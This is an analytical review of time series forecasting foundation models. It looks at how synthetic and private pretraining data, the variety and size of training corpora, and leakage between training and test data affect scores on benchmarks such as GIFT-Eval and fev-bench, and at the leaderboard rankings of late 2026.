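As recently as March 2025, the survey *Empowering Time Series Analysis with Synthetic Data* (2025) cited a study in which models trained only on synthetic data did worse than models trained with real data. By October 2026, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) had listed synthetic pretraining among the ingredients of a model that led three public leaderboards.

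### A private retail corpus

Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, used real data from a company that nobody outside it could have put into a benchmark. Cross-frequency transfer means training one model on daily, weekly and monthly series together. Their corpus held 1.58 billion series of retail demand, from grocery deliveries, online orders and cashierless shops, along with artificial waves, trends and growth curves. This count overstates the variety, because one set of 290 million series appears to be included three times, at different frequencies.

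They trained four kinds of network on this corpus and tested them on 15 public datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and tourism forecasting competitions. Most of these series are economic, industrial, demographic or about tourism, so this test is closer to a domain hold-out than the first Moirai and Chronos tests were. Much of the retail data also cannot cover the same events as the M1 and M3 series, because M1 dates from 1982 and M3 from 2000, before cashierless shops existed.

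Adding the artificial series lowered the quantile-based error of one network, N-BEATS, from 0.116 to 0.108, or about 7%, and the other three improved similarly. The corpus already had over a billion series, so the improvement probably came from patterns that retail demand lacks rather than from the added volume of data.

Olivares and colleagues' main conclusion was that classical methods still won, by 8.2% on the quantile-based score and by 20% on MASE. The 8.2% figure is plausible, since an average of four classical methods beat the retail-trained PatchTST on that score for most of the datasets. The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results table, in which PatchTST has a lower MASE than that average on ten of the fifteen datasets. The classical methods did win by a wide margin on monthly and quarterly tourism.

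One of the four networks was a version of Chronos-Bolt trained on retail demand. Olivares and colleagues also tested the published Chronos-Bolt, whose public corpus included M4, so the two corpora can be roughly compared. The retail-trained version had a lower quantile-based error on five of the six daily, weekly and monthly datasets but a higher one on all four yearly datasets. The two versions differed in some training settings, so the corpus may not explain the whole difference. Still, for monthly economic data, pretraining on retail demand seems to have worked about as well as pretraining on a broad public corpus.

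### How a generator can still fit a benchmark

*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) argues that synthetic pretraining eliminates the risk of direct or indirect overlap with historical heating data. This is correct for the observations themselves. Private data gives weaker protection because outsiders cannot inspect it and it may cover the same dates as the test data.

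But people design the generators, and they usually know the benchmarks. The Chronos-2 experiments show how much the choice of generator can matter. Removing the immediate links lowered the fev-bench score by 2.0 points, while removing the delayed links lowered it by 1.0. On Chronos Benchmark II, the delayed links mattered more. Ansari and colleagues explain the fev-bench result by noting that many of the benchmark's tasks supply inputs whose future values are known, such as planned promotions, and that these inputs usually have an immediate effect.

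If a developer trains ten models on different mixtures of synthetic data generators, scores them all on fev-bench and publishes the best, the published score will be somewhat too high because the developer used the test to choose the training corpus. A leaderboard's leakage column would still show zero, since no test values entered the training data. Using a synthetic corpus doesn't rule out this kind of selection, though nothing suggests that the Chronos-2 team did it.

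### Changing the variety but not the amount

In most comparisons, the more varied corpus is also the larger one. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2025) separated variety from size in *BLAST* by drawing training samples from the same raw data in different ways. They collected 321 billion observations in about 40 million series, leaving out the commonly used benchmarks. Three datasets supplied 88% of the total.

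They described each series by seven properties, including its trend, seasonality, volatility and share of outliers. They turned these properties into 61 numbers and used a standard method to place each series on a two-dimensional map, where similar series lie close together. They then divided the map into a 100-by-100 grid. To draw a training example, the software picks an occupied cell at random, then a series in that cell, then a window from that series. A rare pattern alone in its cell is therefore as likely to be drawn as a cell full of near-identical traffic curves. The software also blends series from up to three cells, much as Chronos blends real series.

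Shao and colleagues trained the base version of Time-MoE with each sampling method and tested it on the four ETT datasets of electricity transformer readings. The table shows the model's mean absolute error on normalised data, averaged over four forecast lengths.

| How training examples were drawn | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every window equally likely | 0.421 |
| A dataset first, then a window from it | 0.414 |
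| Balanced by pattern, without blending | 0.396 |
| Balanced by pattern, with blending | 0.383 |

The full method reduced the error by 9% compared with plain sampling and reached the same validation loss in about 35% of the training steps. The raw data and training set-up were the same, so this is good evidence that variety itself helps. Picking the dataset first, roughly as Moirai and Chronos do, helped much less, which suggests that dataset names are a poor guide to how different the patterns are.

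The test is weak because the ETT readings come from only two stations. Energy is also a familiar field, so the experiment can't show whether balance helps with an unfamiliar one.

Shao and colleagues also retrained three published models on their corpus and tested them on 43 GIFT-Eval tasks, after removing data that overlapped with their own corpus, Moirai's or Time-MoE's. The base versions' MASE fell from 0.888 to 0.760 for Time-MoE, from 0.812 to 0.759 for Moirai and from 0.740 to 0.711 for Chronos-Bolt. These tasks are more varied than ETT, but here the old and new corpora differed in content as well as balance.

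A February 2026 experiment in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* has the same difficulty. It compares two versions of one model, one of which was also trained on a broader set of blended real series. That version did better by a statistically significant margin on TIME, a newer benchmark that neither version had seen. But the paper acknowledges that the amount of data, its composition and the fields it covered all changed together.

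### Changing the amount but not the variety

In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) selected 16.8 billion points from LOTSA, covering 39 datasets and seven fields, and made smaller corpora of 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion points with a similar mix. They scored each trained model on a held-back 5% of the corpus, which they called in-distribution, and on other datasets, which they called out-of-distribution.

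In both cases the error fell roughly as a power law,

$$L(D)\approx\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of training points, $D_c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets how quickly more data helps. Doubling the data reduced the percentage error to about 90% of its previous value on the other datasets, and to about 97% on the held-back data. If the law holds over a longer range, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 30% on the other datasets but by only 10% on the held-back data.

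That would mean extra data helps most where the model has seen least, but the finding depends on the measure. Judged by the training loss, which is based on the probability the model gave to the true value, extra data helped more on the held-back part. The safer conclusion is that more data of the same variety improved forecasts on both kinds of test.

Some of the out-of-distribution data was also fairly similar to the training data. One of the two test collections consists entirely of energy and weather series, and those fields made up over half of the training corpus. The other includes hourly traffic from 862 road sensors, and the corpus contained a weekly dataset with the same number of traffic series, very probably from the same sensors. The paper gives Australian electricity demand as one of its three examples of unseen data but also lists it among the training datasets.

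Yao and colleagues also compared model designs trained on the same data. Moirai's special components improved its in-distribution results, but a plain transformer overtook it on out-of-distribution datasets as the models grew. Chronos also did better than a plain transformer in-distribution and worse out-of-distribution. A design chosen for its in-distribution score may therefore transfer less well to new datasets.

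The most recent scaling study, *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fitted one formula to 21 published models on 23 tasks. The formula predicts a model's error from its size, the length of the history and the number of steps to forecast. When the history is 2,048 steps long, a model with ten times as many parameters has a predicted error only about 3% lower. The formula does not estimate the effect of the training corpus, which also differed between models.

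### When the corpus lacks the field

In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) argue that time series vary too much for one model to serve them all, and doubt that any pretraining corpus can be broad enough. They argue that zero-shot accuracy is closely tied to the domains in the pretraining data. On unseen real data, they found that fine-tuned foundation models did not consistently beat small dedicated models by enough to justify their larger size.

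*Unicorn* (2026) pretrained a model on financial data alone, then fine-tuned it on road traffic or electricity data. The model did no worse than one trained from scratch, but the gains were limited. The benefit was clearer when the pretraining data also included the target dataset's training period. However, that data came from the same series the model had to forecast, so the experiment does not show whether other traffic or electricity data would have helped.

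The best reply comes from Ansari and colleagues, who tested Chronos-2 in two fields missing from its real training data. For the first, river flow, they gave the model past flows for 1,582 German river basins and the actual weather for the year to be predicted. They scored it with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The model's median score was 0.68, against 0.15 without the weather inputs. It could use rainfall without having trained on any rivers, but it was well behind a set of neural networks trained on these basins, which scored 0.90. Chronos-2 matched them after fine-tuning on the basins.

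The second field was respiratory illness in 31 European countries between October 2024 and January 2026. Europe's disease control agency uses a combined forecast from specialist teams. Chronos-2 was competitive with that forecast one week ahead and more accurate at longer range.

These results show that a model can be useful in a field it never trained on, so they don't support the strong version of Karaouli and colleagues' argument. But the river result supports a weaker version, because data from the field still made a large difference. The same result suggests that Chronos-2 transfers an ability to work out from recent history how series are related, which it could have learned from synthetic data.

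### SimpleTimeBench: patterns that should be easy

If models learn general patterns, they should handle the simplest ones. To check this, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, built SimpleTimeBench, which generates series from 28 simple processes, such as straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves and random noise. Each series has 208 steps of history and 48 to forecast. They tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, and reported that all of them have the same three weaknesses.

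The first is a bias towards the historical average. On trends and cycles, forecasts erred towards the average 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model. However, this measure ignores the size of the errors. On straight lines, Chronos-2 erred towards the average 98% of the time, but its error was only about 1% of the error from simply forecasting the average. It was also nearly perfect on a sawtooth wave. Simple trends and cycles are therefore not a serious problem, at least for Chronos-2.

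When series grew exponentially, the true values changed almost twice as much from step to step as Chronos-2's forecasts did. A shortage of such series in the training data is a more likely cause than the rescaling of the input, which might obscure the growth. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on exponential series, several error measures improved by more than half, so the rescaling does not make such forecasts impossible.

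The third weakness is in using leading indicators. In this test, the model also receives a second series that runs 48 steps ahead of the target, so the second series ends with the 48 values to be forecast. This should reduce the error to zero for a random walk, which is otherwise unpredictable, but Chronos-2's error only fell from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value.

In the user guide in the newer Chronos-2 paper, Ansari and colleagues write that the model handles delays best up to about 30 steps, and they recommend fine-tuning or coarser data for longer ones. SimpleTimeBench's delay of 48 steps is outside that range. But Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tested two gauges on the Delaware River, where changes upstream reach the lower gauge about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream gauge reduced Chronos-2's MASE by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. It reduced the MASE of DLinear, a tiny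 model trained on the river data, by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69. So Chronos-2 made little use of the upstream gauge even at a short delay, although with no training on the river it ended up almost as accurate as DLinear.

Fine-tuning on leading indicators alone reduced Chronos-2's errors by 17% to 24%, so its architecture can make some use of them. Fine-tuning on all 28 processes at once brought only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot support all these skills at once, though they accept that longer or different fine-tuning might change the result. Chronos-2 was originally trained for about two million steps on a carefully mixed corpus, so small gains from a short fine-tuning run are weak evidence that the architecture has a fixed limit.

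## GIFT-Eval: a test set paired with a separate training corpus

The Moirai and Chronos papers had each divided the public datasets differently. In late 2024, Salesforce researchers, several of whom had worked on Moirai, proposed a shared division. They published a test set, GIFT-Eval, together with a pretraining collection that contains none of the test datasets. A model trained only on this collection has therefore not seen the test datasets.

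GIFT-Eval has 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven domains. A task is a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length, so one dataset can supply several tasks. The data from Seattle's road sensors, for example, come in five-minute, hourly and daily versions. The five-minute and hourly versions each have a short forecast of 48 steps, a medium one of 480 and a long one of 720. The daily version has only a short forecast, so this dataset supplies seven tasks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks in total, of which 55 are short, 21 medium and 21 long.

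GIFT-Eval reserves the last 10% of each series for testing and divides it into consecutive windows, each as long as the forecast. The model predicts each window from the values before it. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), which describes a later entry, reports 371,330 such windows. Developers can use the first 90% of each series to fit and tune networks such as PatchTST, but a zero-shot model may use it only as context.

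Every task counts equally in the overall score, however many series it has. Of the 97 tasks, 32 come from energy, 20 from web and cloud computing, 15 each from transport and nature, six from economics and finance, five from healthcare and four from sales. The M4 competition provides about 100,000 of the 144,000 series but only six tasks, while solar output in Alabama provides eight. The same models also tend to do well on tasks built from the same dataset, so the 97 scores provide less information than scores from 97 separate datasets would.

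The pretraining collection has 88 datasets, 4.5 million series and about 230 billion observations. The team built it from LOTSA, Moirai's original corpus, by removing the datasets they wanted for the test. As in LOTSA, gridded climate data make up most of the observations.

### What the separation guarantees

A model trained only on this collection has had no exposure to any part of the test datasets, neither the last 10% nor the earlier history. That makes GIFT-Eval a dataset hold-out but not a domain hold-out, because the collection covers all seven fields, often with very similar data. Both the test set and the collection contain five-minute readings from road sensors, in Seattle for the test set and in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area for the collection. The test set also includes M4, and the collection includes M1 and M3, which come from earlier rounds of the same competition.

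The test set and the training corpus also have no common cut-off date. One test dataset contains daily temperatures and rain forecasts for Australian weather stations from 2015 to 2017. The training corpus contains another set of daily readings from Australian stations, which Meyer and colleagues date to between 1900 and 2021. A hot week in March 2017 could therefore appear in both, which would be indirect leakage.

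The guarantee no longer applies if developers train on other data, which they are free to do. This was already a problem in the first set of results. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu and colleagues warned that the public versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had all been trained on some of the test data. Because Moirai's training code was public, they retrained it on the new training corpus and used that version in their main comparison. The results for TimesFM and Chronos may still have benefited from the overlap.

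PatchTST, trained separately on each dataset, came first in that comparison, with a CRPS of 0.563 relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The largest retrained Moirai came second with 0.593. Moirai was ahead on short forecasts (0.602 against 0.628) but well behind on long ones (0.539 against 0.437).

The classical methods used only the last 1,000 values of each series. For five-minute data, that is three and a half days, too short to show a weekly cycle. If a method did not finish a dataset within a day, the team used the seasonal naive forecast's results instead. Automatic ARIMA has exactly the same score as the seasonal naive forecast on all three five-minute Seattle tasks, so its overall score understates what it could do with more history and time.

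### Moirai with and without the overlap

Aksu and colleagues also ran the original Moirai models to see how much the overlap had helped. LOTSA contained test data from five of the datasets: the Seattle sensors, M_DENSE (hourly city traffic), taxi data from Shenzhen, restaurant visits, and daily product sales. It also contained M4 and several other test datasets, but Aksu and colleagues left these out of the comparison, probably because Moirai's developers had held back the end of each series from training.

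The table shows the percentage error (MAPE) relative to the seasonal naive forecast on the three datasets that have results for every forecast length. The first number in each cell is for the original model, which had trained on the test data, and the second is for the retrained model.

| Dataset | Moirai size | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, five-minute | Small | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
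| | Base | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.42 / 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.78 |
| | Large | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | Small | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.91 |
| | Base | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| | Large | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 1.18 | 0.49 / 1.69 |
| Shenzhen taxis, 15-minute | Small | 0.95 / 1.11 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 2.12 / 2.30 |
| | Base | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 2.16 / 2.42 |
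| | Large | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 2.14 / 2.24 |

The original models did better in all nine long comparisons, six of the nine medium ones and seven of the nine short ones. The largest gain on the Seattle data was for Moirai Large at medium length, where its error fell from 85% to 33% of the baseline's.

The leakage table in the GIFT-Eval appendix also lists medium and long results for the hourly Seattle data, but these are wrong. They exactly repeat the short and medium results for hourly M_DENSE, and the full results elsewhere in the appendix show that the numbers belong to M_DENSE. For example, the full results give the retrained Moirai Base a medium-length error of 0.86 on hourly Seattle data, while the leakage table gives 0.65.

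Meyer and colleagues copied these cells when they averaged the results. They reported that leakage lowered the error by 8 percentage points on short forecasts, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. Each point equals 1% of the seasonal naive forecast's error, because the scores are relative to that baseline. The table shows the averages after leaving out the faulty cells, and under two further changes.

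| Average advantage of the original models, in hundredths of the baseline's error | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, as Meyer and colleagues reported it | 8 | 15 | 29 |
| MAPE, without the faulty cells | 8 | 17 | 30 |
| MAPE, also without Moirai Large on M_DENSE | 7 | 10 | 19 |
| CRPS, without the faulty cells | 3 | 11 | 9 |

The copying error matters little. The retrained Moirai Large matters far more because it did much worse on M_DENSE than the smaller retrained models. Its long forecasts there had a relative error of 1.69, compared with 0.61 for Moirai Base, and this result accounts for over 40% of the total gap on long forecasts. The gap is also smaller when measured by CRPS, and it no longer grows steadily with forecast length.

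Even the short-forecast figure overstates the advantage, because Meyer and colleagues averaged only four of the nine dataset versions that have short-forecast results. The other five, which include daily traffic and the two sales datasets, show no average gain. Across all nine, the advantage falls to about 0.03 on MAPE and 0.01 on CRPS.

Meyer and colleagues also concluded that larger models benefit more from leakage, with average gains of 4 for the small model, 13 for Base and 34 for Large. Without the faulty cells, these gains become 5, 14 and 32. Without M_DENSE as well, they become 5, 16 and 16. The data support a difference between the small model and the other two, but the difference between Base and Large comes entirely from M_DENSE.

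### Why the cause is uncertain

The original model's training corpus differed from the retrained model's in more ways than including the test values. It also included the first 90% of the Seattle series, so the original model would have learned the daily pattern at each sensor even if its developers had removed the last 10%. Knowing this pattern might explain much of its advantage on forecasts of two or three days, and a user could legitimately gain the same advantage by fine-tuning a model on past data.

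The new collection also lacks M4 and other datasets that were in LOTSA, which changes how often each remaining dataset appears in training. Chance may have played a part too, since the comparison has only one retrained model of each size. Moirai Large's failure on M_DENSE could simply be due to a poor training run. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* similarly argues that without standard training protocols, it is hard to tell what a new architecture contributes.

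Aksu and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation, and some memorisation is likely on the five-minute Seattle data. The gain there was very large for the two bigger models and small for the smallest, which has less capacity to store details. The gain also disappeared on the daily version of the same data, where the original Moirai Large scored 0.51 and the retrained one 0.49. If the original had become better at forecasting traffic in general, its daily forecasts should have improved too.

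The daily result is also relevant to whether resampled data count as overlap. LOTSA presumably stored the Seattle readings at their original five-minute frequency. Training on them made no difference to daily forecasts and only slightly improved short hourly forecasts, so resampling removed most of the benefit in this case.

Direct leakage did not always help, even at the original frequency. The original and retrained models had almost identical CRPS on short and long forecasts for Shenzhen taxis, and on the restaurant and product sales data. A cleaner experiment would compare models whose corpora differ only in the test values, as Yang and colleagues later did with rain gauges.

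The recorded CRPS results also allow a rough estimate of how much this overlap would change a leaderboard score. If a model improved on the affected tasks as much as the original Moirai did and stayed the same on all others, its geometric mean over the 97 tasks would fall by about 3% based on Moirai Large's improvement, 2% based on Base's and almost nothing based on Small's.

### How the choice of test data changes the ranking

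A fixed list of datasets prevents developers from testing on many and reporting only the ones where their model does well. Meyer and colleagues describe a 2025 study of this problem, *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, by Roque, Cerqueira, Soares and Torgo. In that study, choosing just four datasets could make 46% of the models look like the best one. The choice of datasets affected the rankings of deep-learning models more than those of classical methods.

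The first GIFT-Eval results show how easily this can happen. Six different models had the best CRPS in at least one of the seven fields:

| Field | Best model | CRPS relative to seasonal naive | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | TimesFM | 0.729 | 0.815 |
| Energy | Moirai Large | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| Healthcare | Chronos Large | 0.531 | 0.679 |
| Nature | Moirai Large | 0.378 | 0.404 |
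| Sales | TFT | 0.364 | 0.367 |
| Transport | Moirai Base | 0.478 | 0.506 |
| Web and cloud computing | PatchTST | 0.518 | 0.518 |

PatchTST ranked first overall, although it was best in only one field, because it was close to the best in all the others. A foundation model would have ranked first if the benchmark had included more healthcare and economics tasks.

Ranking the models by number of wins gives yet another order. Crossformer, a network trained on each dataset, came first on 16 of the 97 tasks, more than any other model, but on the daily M4 series its CRPS was 276 times the baseline's. Some of its wins are also hard to believe. On one set of taxi forecasts, its percentage error was about two trillionths of the baseline's, which suggests a fault in the scoring or data processing.

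Models from 2026 are closer together, but the mix of tasks still affects their order. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) compares its model, t0-beta, with the largest version of Datadog's Toto 2.0 on fev-bench. t0-beta won 69% of the comparisons on the 42 tasks that supply extra inputs, such as weather or planned promotions, but only 29% on the other 58. Benchmarks built from each group alone could easily have ranked the two models in opposite orders. GIFT-Eval has few such inputs. The technical report on the same family of models, *$t_0$* (2026), uses none of them and treats GIFT-Eval as a test of forecasting each series from its own past.

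*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) sorts benchmark series into eight groups by structure instead of field. On GIFT-Eval's short forecasts, Google's TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in six groups and Toto 2.0 in the other two, by margins of 1% or less. On medium forecasts, Chronos-2 had a much lower error than TimesFM-3 in one group (0.608 against 0.710). Still, TimesFM-3 came first in at least five of the eight groups on every set of tasks. Its lead over those rivals is therefore fairly broad, and only a quite deliberate choice of test data would hide it.

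### How fev-bench handles overlap

Developers submitting to GIFT-Eval are asked to declare whether their model trained on test data, so readers can leave out the models that did. fev-bench keeps such models in the ranking but replaces their scores on the tasks whose data they trained on with those of the older Chronos-Bolt. *Tafsut* (2026), which introduces another forecasting model, follows the fev-bench protocol in its own comparison.

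Suppose a model's error without leakage would be half the seasonal naive forecast's on all 100 tasks, giving it a skill score of 50%. If it has trained on the data for ten of them, and leakage cuts its error there to a quarter of the baseline's, its uncorrected skill score would be 53.3%. If Chronos-Bolt's error on those ten tasks is 0.6 times the baseline's, replacing the model's results there with Chronos-Bolt's lowers the score to 49.1%. This removes the advantage from leakage but leaves the score slightly below the 50% the model would have earned without it.

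That penalty grows as new models outperform Chronos-Bolt by wider margins. The replacement would raise the score of a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt, unless leakage had already raised it more. The method also depends on knowing what each model trained on. If a developer overlooks an overlap, the model keeps its inflated score.

Another solution is to enter a different version of the model. *Timestral* (2026), Mistral's technical report on its forecasting models, lists two GIFT-Eval entries for NXAI's TiRex-2, one labelled "pretrained" and the other "zero-shot". Presumably the first was trained on the earlier part of the test datasets and the second was not. For fev-bench, NXAI used a version specific to that benchmark. Tailored versions can give each benchmark a cleaner test, but the scores no longer describe a single model that a user could download.

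### The rankings in late 2026

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reported that the model had the best average rank among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. In September, The Forecasting Company also placed it first on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, with t0-beta third on both. By mid-October, Mistral's largest Timestral model, with 209 million parameters, had taken first place on all three.

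The table combines the developers' reports with the July score that Chen and Wang gave for Chronos-2. Lower is better in the two GIFT-Eval columns, and higher is better in the fev-bench column.

| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | below 0.452 | below 0.661 | above 49.4% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 0.452 | 0.661 | 49.4% |
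| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7% |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | IBM | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7% |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | Datadog | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 0.485 | – | 47.3% |

The table gives limits for Timestral's scores because the model beat t0-gamma on every measure in Mistral's comparison. The 2024 results do not belong in the same table because the scoring seems to have changed. Automatic ARIMA, for example, had a CRPS of 0.811 in the original paper and 0.912 in the July 2026 snapshot.

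This order applies to single pretrained models, but GIFT-Eval also accepts combinations of models and AI agents that choose among forecasting methods. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* ranked 133 complete submissions in September, with a combination called STRIDE + Synapse first and the EXAONE Forecast Agent second. STRIDE + Synapse had an average rank of 15.1 across the 97 tasks, so it often ranked well below first on individual tasks. Average rank also depends on which other submissions are included. When the TeeMoE team added their own model, which came third, STRIDE + Synapse's average rank worsened to 15.4 although its forecasts had not changed.

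Developers disclose different amounts about overlap. Google's announcement gives the size of TimesFM-3's corpus, over a trillion real and synthetic observations, but does not list the datasets or mention any check against the benchmarks. Mistral says Timestral forecasts "zero-shot on data it has never seen". Mistral's GIFT-Eval comparison covers 83 entries, some pretrained and some zero-shot. The Forecasting Company compares only zero-shot versions and uses the fev-bench results corrected for overlap.

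IBM is more open about its data. Red Hat Research Quarterly reports that the developers of PatchTST-FM trained it entirely on public datasets, so outsiders can check them for overlap with the test data. The article compares the model only with entries free of test-data leakage, and for Amazon it uses Chronos-2-Synth, the version trained without real series. IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card* likewise ranked the first version in the top five in March 2026 only among "replicable, zero-shot models".

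*Tafsut* archived both leaderboards on 24 November 2026 and confirmed that the weights were available for 47 of the 61 zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval and 34 of the 39 on fev-bench. Anyone can use the weights to rerun the test and confirm the score, but cannot tell from them which series the model trained on.

The gaps between the top models are small enough that overlap could change their order. Halving the error on one of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks lowers the overall score by 0.7%, and t0-gamma's CRPS is only 0.8% lower than TimesFM-3's. An overlap like the original Moirai's, which improved its largest model's score by about 3%, would be enough to reverse that order. Timestral's first place is harder to explain by overlap, because it leads on three benchmarks with different datasets and overlap would have to favour it on all of them.

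## Tracing which datasets have been used for training

Meyer and colleagues read the papers, and sometimes the source code, behind 22 published models to find out which datasets the models had been trained on. They recorded whether each model's developers had used a dataset only for pretraining, split it by date into training and test parts, or kept it for zero-shot tests.

Only about 24 of the survey's 401 datasets (6%) had not been used to train any of the models. In an earlier version of the survey, which covered 15 models, the share was 7%. Meyer and colleagues found no developers who had tested their own model on its training data. Problems arise when someone compares models from different papers, because one model's training data is often another's test data.

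The other 94% combines the training data of different models, and any one model may have used only a small part of it. Suppose ten developers each train a model on a different tenth of a collection. A fair comparison of two of those models can still use 80% of the datasets, but a comparison of all ten has none left, even though each model trained on only 10%. The 6% therefore matters most for leaderboards that compare many models, and the 24 or so datasets left are unlikely to represent every field well.

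Hyndman cites the 6% when advising organisations to test models on their own data instead of relying on public leaderboards. The advice is sound, since a company's private records are unlikely to be in any model's training data. But the figure cannot show that a particular score is too high, because that depends on which datasets that model was trained on.

### One dataset under several names

Two datasets show how hard this tracing can be. The first is the Monash archive's Australian electricity demand, which gives half-hourly figures for five states. The second is solar output in Alabama. Different developers have used each of them in different ways:

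| Dataset | Trained on it in full | Trained on the earlier part | Kept it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | Lag-Llama, Timer | Moirai | Chronos, TimesFM |
| Alabama solar output | Chronos, TTM (Tiny Time Mixers) | – | Moirai, TiRex |

The Australian data can't be used for a fair zero-shot comparison of Chronos with Lag-Llama or with Timer, another pretrained model. Part of the data also circulates as a separate dataset called Elecdemand, with every value divided by 1,000, apparently to convert megawatts to gigawatts. A search for identical values would find no match between the two datasets. But most models rescale their input, so in Chronos, for example, 5,200 megawatts and 5.2 gigawatts become the same value.

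The solar datasets come from simulated 2006 output for solar plants across the United States. A popular extract, usually called Solar, covers 137 plants in Alabama at ten-minute steps. GIFT-Eval also has hourly, daily and weekly versions, while Chronos was trained on five-minute and hourly series from the nationwide collection. Comparing the number of series or the individual values would not show that these datasets share a source. For example, a daily total can be calculated from the ten-minute file but does not appear in it.

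The dates reported for a dataset can also be wrong. The dataset that most benchmarks call Electricity, and some call ECL, was first published in 2015 as ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014. *FoundTS* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, describes it as covering July 2016 to July 2019. Anyone who relied on those dates when setting a training cut-off at the end of 2015 would wrongly conclude that all the data came after the cut-off.

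Matching datasets by source can also produce false alarms. The Monash and GluonTS collections both include a ride-hailing dataset and cite the same online source for it, but Meyer and colleagues found that the two datasets contain different vehicles.

### Accidental overlaps in published benchmarks

With records like these, researchers have accidentally tested models on data the models were trained on. Meyer and colleagues describe three cases. In one, *Analyzing the Performance of Time Series Foundation Models for Short-term Load Forecasting*, a peer-reviewed 2024 paper by Saravanan and others, used the Electricity dataset, which was in the training data of every pretrained model it tested. In another, Montet, Pasquier and Wolf used a Spanish energy dataset in 2025 that the pretrained models in their comparison had also trained on. Chronos had a percentage error of 4.9 on that dataset, against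 8.1 for TiDE, the best of the networks fitted from scratch. An overlap shared by every pretrained model distorts comparisons among those models less than it distorts comparisons with models fitted from scratch, such as the one between Chronos and TiDE.

The third case is FoundTS, whose zero-shot tests included three datasets (Electricity, Traffic and Solar) that one or more of TimesFM, UniTS and TTM had been trained on. Meyer and colleagues report that the overlap gave these models a lead of 47% to 184% in mean squared error over the best models without it. On the other datasets, the best model led by only 0.3% to 14%.

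The figures must mean that the rivals' errors were 47% to 184% higher, since an error cannot be 184% lower than another. These percentages match two results for 96-step forecasts. On Traffic, UniTS had an error of 0.481, 47% higher than TimesFM's 0.327. On Solar, Timer had an error of 0.549, 184% higher than TTM's 0.193.

These gaps are weak evidence that leakage caused the advantage. TimesFM has 200 million parameters and UniTS has 2.4 million, so TimesFM might have outperformed UniTS on Traffic without any overlap. Comparing the gaps with those on other datasets doesn't rule this out, because a large model may have a bigger advantage on hundreds of road sensors than on eight exchange rates. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that a proper estimate would compare models on the same datasets.

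The size of the effect also depends on the choice of rival and forecast length. TimesFM had apparently not trained on Solar either, and its error was only 111% higher than TTM's. On longer forecasts, TTM's lead disappeared altogether:

| Mean squared error on Solar | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, trained on the data | 0.193 | 0.216 | 1.404 | 1.286 | 0.775 |
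| TimesFM | 0.408 | 0.466 | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| Timer | 0.549 | 0.631 | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.660 |

On average, TTM did worse than the two models it beat on short forecasts, probably for a reason unrelated to leakage. Li, Qiu and colleagues note that TTM cannot forecast an arbitrary number of steps, and its error more than doubled between 192 and 336 steps on one of the ETT transformer datasets. The model's design affected these scores at least as much as any overlap did.

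*TSFM-Bench*, the benchmark's next version, came out in June 2025. It still counts the three datasets as zero-shot tests and presents the results as evidence of strong generalisation. Some scores changed a great deal between versions. For example, UniTS's average error on Traffic rose from 0.497 to 1.015. Repeating the Traffic comparison with the new averages would make TimesFM's supposed benefit from leakage several times larger, although its training data had not changed.

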